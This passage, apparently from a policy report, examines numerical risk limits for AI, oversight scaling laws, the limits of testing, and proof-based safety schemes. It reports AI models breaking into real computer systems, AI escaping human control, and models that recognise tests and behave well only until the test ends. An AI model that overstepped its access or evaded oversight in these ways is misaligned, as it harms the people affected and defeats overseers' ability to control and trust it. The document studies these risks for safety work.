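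An estimate can be more forgiving if it only helps to set a capability threshold. Imagine that a risk model gives these results for a model without safeguards, depending on the hardest of five laboratory-planning tasks it can solve:

| Hardest task solved | Estimated risk | If the true risk is ten times higher | If it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 million |
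| Second | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Third | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Fourth | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Fifth | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 |

With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the regulator would require stronger safeguards for any model that could solve the fourth task. If the estimates were ten times too low, it should have required them at the second task, and if they were ten times too high, it could have waited until the fifth. A tenfold error is quite possible, given the gap between the human panel and the language model, so a cautious regulator might choose the second task. The estimate would still have been useful because it narrowed the choice and made the reason for caution explicit. Testers would then only have to check whether a model could solve the chosen task.

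The language model sometimes predicted that an AI would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task in addition to all the easier ones. As AI capability increased, the estimated risk might therefore cross the limit more than once, and someone would have to decide which crossing counted.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They reason that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it cannot do so with a number that lacks a sound basis.

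A regulator could estimate the risk of human extinction from AI using past events, theory, or personal judgment. Insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never caused anything like human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have records of small impacts and a physical theory that connects the two, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 percent. Among people with strong forecasting records, the median was 0.38 percent, and a quarter gave a figure close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few had changed their minds.

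A good record on other questions would not show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for their scores to have a 95 percent chance of showing which forecaster is better.

That number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck makes the difference in skill harder to detect. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1 percent, a rough calculation suggests about 1,000 would be enough. But for a limit of 1 in 100,000, as in *Affirmative safety*, the same calculation gives about a million questions on events at least that rare, all with known outcomes. Nobody has such a record, so the objection holds for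 the limits regulators would want to use.

Tokson thinks governments should act despite the uncertainty. He replied that if a new technology might cause a catastrophe, they can reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks the estimates have more basis than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, because a forecaster can divide the path to extinction into parts, such as AI surpassing humans, AI pursuing the wrong goals, and a more capable species displacing another. Each part has some precedent, and the forecaster can multiply their probabilities.

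His first argument is stronger, but it supports precaution rather than a numerical limit, because anyone who judges the danger to be real can choose the option with the least bad worst case without estimating how likely the danger is. The second does not remove the disagreement. If reasonable people estimate the probability of each of the three parts at anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, the product can range from 0.1 to 12.5 percent.

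Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defended probabilities as an aid to discussion. She works for the forecasting website Metaculus, so she has an interest in the question. She points out that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but in vaguer words. Numbers also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while some newspapers were still publishing articles that said it would not happen.

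That is a fair point in favour of forecasting, but the invasion was likely and only weeks away, so it is weak evidence that anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. Hickman doesn't claim that anyone can. She thinks such exercises help policymakers mainly by identifying warning signs and scenarios to avoid, and that the exact figures matter less.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about extinction, and their objection applies less to criminal misuse of AI. There are thousands of past ransomware cases, so SaferAI's estimates of attacks without AI have the kind of basis that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, even if the records are poor. Its estimates of how much future AI will help attackers have much less basis. Biological attacks are even harder to estimate, because there have been few of them and a regulator would be most concerned about one worse than any so far. Narayanan and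 Kapoor also accept that forecasts of AI's progress on particular tests are useful for policy, and a regulator would need those forecasts to predict when AI will reach a capability threshold.

The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, so they treat an unreliable risk estimate as a reason not to restrict it. *Affirmative safety* puts the burden on the developer, so the same unreliability counts against release. Northlake has no better way to show that Heron's risk is below 1 in 100,000 than its critics have to show that the risk is above that limit. If the regulator insisted on a well-founded number, Northlake could not sell Heron until the science improved. The limit would keep very few models off the market if the regulator accepted whatever number Northlake's experts produced.

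## One in 100 million per year: bounds on the chance of losing control

The example limits in *Affirmative safety* allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, wants developers to show that the chance of human extinction is below about 1 in 100 million per year. His limit is about a thousand times lower.

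In his *Written Statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum, Russell wrote that developers should "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, as the makers of aircraft and medicines must. Two years later, in Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he proposed a numerical limit. If an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, he reasoned, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

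### From a nuclear accident to extinction

The nuclear figure that Russell starts from is stricter than most regulators' limits for a meltdown. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists the targets of several countries. Japan and the United States limit the chance of damage to a reactor's core to 1 in 10,000 per year, while Russia, France, Finland and Canada aim for 1 in 100,000. Only Russia and France have a target of one in ten million, and it applies to a large release of radioactivity, which is rarer and worse than a meltdown. Russell has also varied the figure. According to Koch's *Germansplaining*, he put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million at a conference in Munich in January 2026, but still arrived at one in 100 million for extinction, which he compared to the risk from an asteroid.

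Russell has not explained why the limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a nuclear accident, rather than a million times lower. Suppose a large release of radioactivity would kill 1,000 people. If the limit for such a release is 1 in 10 million per year, the expected toll is one death every 10,000 years. For the extinction of eight billion people to have the same expected toll, its limit would have to be about 1 in 80 trillion per year. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million permits an expected 80 deaths a year, so it is lenient by this measure.

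The nuclear limits also apply to each plant separately. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors just met the target of one in ten million per year, the chance of a large release somewhere would be about 1 in 25,000 per year. A limit on extinction would have to cover the whole AI industry. The exact number is therefore a judgment, but a limit looser than the one for a single French reactor would be hard to defend.

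Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that a regulation is effective only if complying with it necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would presumably be "null", German for zero. No evidence could show that a risk is zero, so a regulator who took this literally could never approve anything. A few weeks later he told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, which is closer to his original proposal.

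### Are AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous?

To test the claim, one has to convert a chance of extinction over many years into a chance per year. If R is the total chance over T years and the risk is the same every year, then

annual risk = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T)

For a 10 percent chance over 30 years, this gives 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35 percent a year. That is 350,000 times the limit of 1 in 100 million, well inside Russell's range. Other starting points give other multiples:

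| Estimated chance of extinction | Chance per year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 1,050,000 |
| 25% over 30 years | 0.95% | 950,000 |
| 10% over 30 years | 0.35% | 350,000 |
| 10% over 100 years | 0.11% | 105,000 |
| 2.5% over 30 years | 0.084% | 84,000 |
| 0.38% between late 2022 and 2100 | 0.0049% | 4,900 |

Russell's range of 100,000 to a million thus matches a 10 percent chance spread over a century at the low end and a decade at the high end. With the stricter limit of one in a billion, every multiple would be ten times larger.

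Russell has since used much bigger multiples. In Munich he said that AI companies were off by a factor of 10 million. In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said "10 to 50 million". These figures come from dividing a total chance of 10 to 50 percent by an annual limit of 1 in 100 million. That is correct only if the whole risk falls in a single year, so his earlier, smaller multiple is more defensible.

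The arithmetic is easy, but the 10 percent is an opinion, not a measurement. Whitworth lists 25 percent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai and 20 percent from Elon Musk. These are estimates of "P(doom)", which Whitworth defines as the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity, and a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did specify extinction when he gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10 percent within a decade (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

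Many of these estimates are also about systems that do not exist yet. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell said that company heads put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent "if they succeed in their project", meaning if they build superintelligence. To get the overall risk, that estimate has to be multiplied by the chance that they succeed. Russell told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25 percent chance of the necessary breakthroughs before the AI investment bubble bursts. Multiplied by a 10 percent chance of extinction, that gives 2.5 percent, the fifth row of the table. This understates his overall estimate, since he expects someone to build such systems eventually even if the bubble bursts. But most of the danger would come from later systems, so the 10 percent does not describe "our AI systems".

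Still, the risk is over the limit even on very sceptical estimates. The last row uses the median estimate of the forecasters with strong records in the late 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, which puts the risk at about 4,900 times the limit. Even a one in a million chance of AI ending humanity in the next 30 years would be about three times Russell's limit. To believe that AI is within the limit, a person has to be almost certain that it cannot cause extinction, as some of those forecasters were.

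Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues against this kind of reasoning. Almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, but the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. Russell reasonably uses severity to choose the limit. The objection has more force against his multiples, because they depend on the probability, and his only evidence for that is other people's opinions.

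### The Compton constant and the Trinity test

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which he and his students named the "Compton constant". In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to "feel good" about their systems. He hoped that if several companies calculated the number and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

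The name refers to Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who ran the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, scientists on the project asked whether an atomic explosion could become hot enough to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists calculated that it could not, as Homeland Security News Wire recounts. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

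Compton's famous probability comes from his 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to the Guardian, he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were "slightly less" than one in three million. Buck's article gave a figure nine times higher, three in one million, as the level of risk above which Compton would have stopped the project.

Neither version matches the physics well. Bethe and his colleagues compared how fast the air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it, which gives a margin of safety rather than a probability. The main reason for doubt was that the argument itself might be wrong, so in Ord and colleagues' terms, p₀ was close to zero and almost all the risk lay in 1 − c. When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), they still recommended further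 work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The Trinity test is therefore a good precedent for investigating a possible catastrophe before going ahead, but a poor one for expressing its probability as a percentage. The physicists also had a theory of the reaction they were worried about, while AI developers have no comparable theory.

Compton had a cut-off, at least in Buck's account, but Tegmark's proposal in the Guardian doesn't include one. A company could calculate a Compton constant of 90 percent, publish it and carry on, and it would have done everything Tegmark asked. The proposal would need something like Russell's limit to stop a company from going ahead.

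### How weaker systems might oversee stronger ones

Tegmark and his students made a start on the calculation themselves. Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a common plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They treated supervision as a game between two players of unequal ability and scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under the standard chess formula, a player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect to score

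1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so someone 400 points behind can expect 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Each model in the study has one rating for general ability and another for oversight. Very weak models do very badly at the oversight game, and small improvements in general ability don't help. Above a certain point, a model's oversight rating rises in a straight line with its general ability, then levels off once it has mastered the game. Baek and colleagues fitted this pattern to each of four games so they could estimate how an overseer would do against a system of any given strength.

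They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that works, people trust the stronger model too and use it to supervise one that is stronger still. Smaller steps make each level easier, but every level adds another chance to fail. Suppose the strongest system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, and the game favours overseers by 400 points because lies are easier to spot than to tell. Under the chess formula, oversight would succeed 50 percent of the time with one level, 58 percent with two, 56 percent with three and 52 percent with four. Two levels work best with these invented figures, and Baek and colleagues worked out the best number for their own games in a similar way.

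Their results for a gap of 400 points in general ability were:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Mafia is a party game in which players try to identify hidden killers among them, and Backdoor Code is about flaws someone deliberately hid in a program. Success rates fall further if the supervised system is stronger than this.

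### Where the 90 percent comes from

Tegmark told the Guardian he had found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The newspaper did not print his working, but the figure is very close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames. Getting from those games to a 90 percent chance of losing control takes several further assumptions, which a simple formula makes visible:

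P(loss of control) = h × f × s

Here h is the chance that the stronger system tries to escape control, f is the chance that oversight then fails, and s is the chance that nothing else stops it. The result is 90 percent if the superintelligence is certain to be hostile (h = 1), there is no other safeguard (s = 1), and f is 0.9. That value of f assumes that the superintelligence is about 400 points ahead of its first overseer and that real supervision is as hard as finding hidden flaws in code.

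All of these are open to dispute. If supervision resembles Debate instead, f falls to 0.483. If there is also an even chance that the system is hostile and an even chance that other safeguards fail, the result is about 12 percent. But a superintelligence might be far more than 400 points ahead, which would raise f above 0.9. The ratings come from models that existed by April 2025, and nobody knows whether the straight lines continue as far as superintelligence.

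The difference between 12 and 90 percent matters a great deal in deciding how worried to be, but both are far above Russell's limit if every loss of control ends in extinction. Even a 12 percent chance spread over 30 years would be more than 400,000 times too high. Oversight of this kind could not plausibly meet the limit on its own. Under the chess formula, an overseer that failed only once in 100 million games would need to be rated 3,200 points above the system it supervised, but the plan is for the overseer to be the weaker player. No human chess player has ever reached a rating of 3,200.

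### Why testing cannot establish the limit

A developer might hope to avoid all this theory by running the system for a long time and showing that nothing goes wrong. The amount of testing it would need is easy to work out. If a system has a chance p of failing in any year, the chance that it runs for n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing it:

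(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For Russell's limit, p is 1 in 100 million, so the developer needs 300 million system-years without a failure. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent changes the 3 to 4.6 and the requirement to 460 million system-years. Nearly all of the difficulty therefore comes from the low limit rather than the level of confidence.

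Northlake, the invented developer, might try to save time by testing 10,000 copies of its model Heron at once. After three years it would have 30,000 system-years of testing, enough to show that each copy fails less than once in 10,000 years. But if it plans to sell access to 10,000 copies, any of which could cause the disaster, each copy's share of the limit is only 1 in a trillion per year. Testing 10,000 copies for a year is equivalent to only one year of the planned service, and Northlake would still need 300 million such years. The copies are also identical, so they could all share a flaw that testing misses because it appears only in an unusual situation.

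The 3/p rule assumes that the test conditions match real use and that the system stays the same, and neither is likely here. A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Developers also replace their models every few months, and testing has to start over with each new one. If the failure is human extinction, no one would be left to record it, so any record people can examine will show no such failure, however high the risk was.

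Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the general problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, when aircraft makers had begun to rely on software for functions limited to one failure in a billion hours. Testing could support only far weaker claims, so they also considered the other evidence available, including the rate at which engineers were finding and fixing faults, mathematical models of how a system's parts combine, and good engineering practice. Together these would support a stronger claim than any could alone, but still not a strong enough one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was then no way to validate such extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software, and that engineers had to take this into account. They were considering programs that people had written line by line, which frontier models are not.

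Northlake could partly get around this problem by testing for a less rare event that has to happen first. If a system can cause extinction only after escaping its operators' control, Northlake could use 3,000 failure-free system-years to show that escapes happen less than once in 1,000 system-years. It would then need to show that an escape has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to extinction. The first step is feasible and worth doing, but the second is a guess about an event nobody has seen.

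Real escapes and break-ins have happened more often than Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. That is about one per 120 million transcripts, but Russell's limit is per year, and the four break-ins happened within a few months.

### Russell's answer: safe by construction

In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell called it a trap to take AI systems as given and then try to make them safe, and compared this to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He wants developers to build systems that are "safe by construction", from parts they understand and in a way that lets them analyse the whole, so that "we don't have to do any testing".

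Russell also replies to companies that call a standard of high confidence impossible to meet. He imagines that early aviation had rejected engines and wings and instead bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. When the breeders apply for a certificate, the regulator points out that in all the tests the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back when they can prove that the birds are safe with very high probability. The breeders cannot do so because they chose birds. In Russell's view, AI companies have likewise chosen a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, and the public has no duty to lower the standard for them.

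This is a good answer to the complaint that the standard is unfair, but it does less to show that anyone could meet it. Aircraft makers test their designs as well as designing for safety, because a designer's assumptions can be wrong. The same is true of an AI system designed to be safe by construction. Suppose the design removes all risk if the reasoning behind it is sound, but the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 per year if it isn't. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the total risk stays below 1 in 100 million per year only if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning is below one in a million. Published scientific arguments are flawed far more often than that. Russell's phrase about not having to test is best read as an ideal, since he would also keep an off switch and a detector for violations as a backup.

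Because "safe" is too vague a property to prove, for now he asks developers to prove only that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Under his Senate proposal, a system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately. Taken literally, that rule would have applied in 2026 to the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organizations' computers during tests. He described the red lines as necessary for safety but not sufficient, so proving that a system would never cross them would not show that the chance of extinction was below 1 in 100 million.

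Russell wants developers to meet such conditions however fast they work. When Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to pace the frontier, Russell replied that just slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* quotes him asking for "a barrier across the track", which a developer could pass only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties. His own group has been working on systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people switch them off. By 2024 the group had a version that could help a player build things in Minecraft, but Russell said a replacement for ChatGPT was still some distance away.

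## Mathematical guarantees: Guaranteed Safe AI and Bayesian bounds on harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches to making AI systems safe by construction, in which each system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

Above some level of risk or capability, they would put the burden of proof on the developer, who must provide evidence that justifies high confidence that the system is safe. They think tests alone cannot justify that confidence, and they use bridges to explain why theory matters. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. The paper does not set a risk limit for AI. They recommend that society choose one,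 ideally through collective deliberation, and focus on how a developer could show that a system is within it.

### Three parts of one system

Suppose that Northlake connects its model Heron to a machine that makes DNA. Drug companies describe what they need, Heron designs a sequence, and the machine produces it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar application, in which the system checks each sequence and confirms that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. The guarantee needs three parts:

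| Part | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The state of the world and an action, such as making a certain sequence | Probabilities for what happens next, or several sets of probabilities if nobody knows which set is right |
| Safety specification | Heron's way of choosing actions, and the world model | A number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that an order leads to a dangerous pathogen |
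| Verifier | Heron's way of choosing actions, and the world model | A calculated value or range for that number |

Suppose the risk limit is 1 in a million per order. If the verifier finds that the risk from a sequence is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 2 million, the machine makes the sequence. If the range for another sequence is 1 in 10 million to 3 in a million, the machine does not make it, because the upper end is over the limit, even though the true risk may be well under it.

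Heron can remain a black box because the verifier checks what it proposes to do. The limit applies to each order separately, so 1,000 orders a year, each just under the limit, would carry a total annual risk of about 1 in 1,000.

### From tests to proof

A developer can build each part more or less rigorously. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

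| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test against models from science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
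| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognize human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
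| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where problems seem most likely |
| 8 | | | A search that also measures how much it has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

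The verifier's scale therefore runs from test evidence through probability bounds to proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Their definition of Guaranteed Safe AI is looser and also admits asymptotic guarantees, under which an estimate is only certain to approach the right answer as the computer keeps working. Northlake has to decide about an order today, when a verifier with this kind of guarantee could still be badly wrong.

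A high level on one scale also does not make up for a low level on another. Northlake could write a list of banned sequences and prove that the program controlling its machine never sends any of them to be made. The proof would be at level 9 or 10 and would need no world model, because it concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. But it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a customer who orders two harmless fragments and joins them.

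To rule out harm itself, Northlake needs a specification about outcomes, which requires a model of biology. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Northlake would have to learn those facts from data, so its proof would be only as reliable as what it learned.

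The customers also need modelling. A model that predicted people accurately might itself amount to a human-level AI, and probably nobody could audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues instead suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. If the list for Heron includes customers joining fragments from different orders, the guarantee becomes more useful, but the machine will refuse more legitimate work.

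### What a wrong model does to a proof

Apart from proofs that hold in every possible world, these guarantees are all relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps, the system should meet it in reality with probability at least

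(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose Northlake's model of biology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about each order. The chance that it is right about 1,000 orders in a row is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so even with a flawless proof, the specification would have up to a 9.5 percent chance of failing. For that chance to be below 1 in 100,000, the model could be wrong no more than about once in 100 million orders. This calculation is a version of Ord and colleagues' formula, with the world model as the part of the argument that may be unsound.

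Northlake could verify the system for only ten orders at a time, then stop the machine until the system is verified for the next ten. The proof would be easier to find, and each batch would have a 99.9 percent chance of meeting the specification. But the chance that all of a hundred batches meet it falls back to about 90 percent unless someone corrects the model's errors between batches. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a simpler backup system if they diverge. A DNA machine can stop, but a self-driving car needs a backup that can bring it safely to the roadside.

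As with SaferAI's risk models, a regulator who disagrees with the result can find and dispute the assumption behind it, such as the one about joined fragments. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections have made some nuclear treaties possible.

### Proof at every stage

In *Provably safe systems*, published eight months earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) asked for mathematical proof at every step. They imagine terrorists who want to use AI to design and release a virus. The AI would not produce the design without a proof that it was safe. Computer chips would not run an uncertified AI, and chip factories would not sell chips that lacked this check. DNA machines and drones would not operate without safety proofs of their own. If one barrier had a gap, the others would remain.

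Their main tool is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. An AI may write both the program and the proof, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. For one widely used proof language, the checker is only 300 lines of Python. If the checker works and the axioms are sound, the AI cannot prove something false, no matter how clever it is.

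Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the software in such a world to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover knowledge and methods, and other AI systems would translate these into code. Northlake would have to replace Heron, which is a much bigger change than adding a verifier.

They argue that this is the only path that guarantees control. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that is true in every situation its axioms allow has a proof. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how.

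The reasoning works for a completely described computer but is weaker for the world around it, where the axioms leave a great deal open. If a sequence's safety doesn't follow from Northlake's axioms, the axioms allow some situation in which the sequence does harm, but that situation may be impossible in reality. A missing proof can therefore reflect an incomplete description of biology rather than a real danger. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

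Among other research problems, Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving that bad outcomes have probabilities below specified limits, so they do not insist on zero risk everywhere. This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues want. The papers differ more over what to accept in the meantime. Dalrymple and colleagues would use tests, partial guarantees and proofs together, and improve them as the science allows. Tegmark and Omohundro think anything short of proof invites attack, because a clever adversary can manipulate evidence and beliefs.

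### What ARIA's programme has changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put some of this into practice. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

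The first big change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA had been close to choosing a team, but he thought it more likely than not that no team would have been worth the money.

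ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and moved the money for applications towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains the change in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. Besides a technical reason, she gives a political one, which is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to verify ordinary software and critical infrastructure.

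This is much less ambitious than a confidence standard for frontier AI. A verified operating system would make it harder for Heron to break into a hospital's computers, but it would not show that Heron is safe to release. Such a system could still remove some of the ways a dangerous model does harm, and it does not depend on every developer agreeing to a gatekeeper.

The new goal has a precedent. HACMS, an American military research programme, produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The proofs took so much human work that few organizations could copy the approach. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA, which wants to find out whether AI can reduce that work.

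In late 2026 ARIA put £22 million into eight projects to test this on production-grade software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has opened a further call for teams to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate partner attacking each system they verify. These attacks matter because a proof covers only the threats its authors wrote down.

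By December, the page described what the eight projects might achieve, but it reported only preparatory work and no measured results. A team working on medicine supply had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and begun testing possible products with companies.

The rest of the programme is building open-source tools. One group of projects is designing a common language for models of systems as different as electronic circuits and the climate. Another is building a database that accepts a claim only if a valid proof comes with it. A third is working on ways for people to review specifications and assumptions because, as Ammann explains, people still have to trust these when a machine checks the proofs.

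### Blocking an action that a plausible theory calls dangerous

Bengio has approached the same problem through probability. A verifier that uses one world model gives no protection if that model is wrong, so he and his co-authors want it to consider many rival models, which they call theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a verifier can put a reliable upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm. If the limit exceeds a set threshold, the verifier blocks the action.

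They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the other estimates can pull the average below the correct one. If it always uses the most pessimistic estimate, the true risk can't be higher than that.

A committee that included every imaginable theory would forbid everything, so the system has to discard some. It first gives each theory a probability, called the prior. As data comes in, it raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The updated probability is called the posterior. The system then ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked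 above it.

The paper's main result for realistic data says how small α has to be. Let δ be the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action the system considers,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

This assumes that the system can number its theories 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. The user needs an estimated lower bound on that prior to choose α. The system must also calculate the posteriors correctly and work out how much harm each theory predicts. The data does not have to be independent samples, and conditions may change over time.

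Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for independent samples from an unchanging source. The system multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the result does not specify how much data is enough, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent samples unrealistic.

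### Three theories about one sequence

Suppose Northlake's verifier has three theories about how a new DNA sequence behaves in human cells. It gave each a prior of one third, and laboratory data has since favoured the first:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the total down to this rank | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the sequence is almost certainly harmless | 90% | 0.90 / 0.90 = 100% | 1 in a million |
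| B: it can occasionally produce a toxin | 8% | 0.08 / 0.98 = 8.2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| C: it can make a common virus more dangerous | 2% | 0.02 / 1.00 = 2% | 1 in 100 |

Northlake blocks any order with a risk above 1 in 100,000. Its decision depends entirely on α:

| α | Plausible theories | Upper limit on the risk | Decision | Confidence that the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A | 1 in a million | Allow | Just under 70% |
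| 0.05 | A and B | 1 in 10,000 | Block | Just under 85% |
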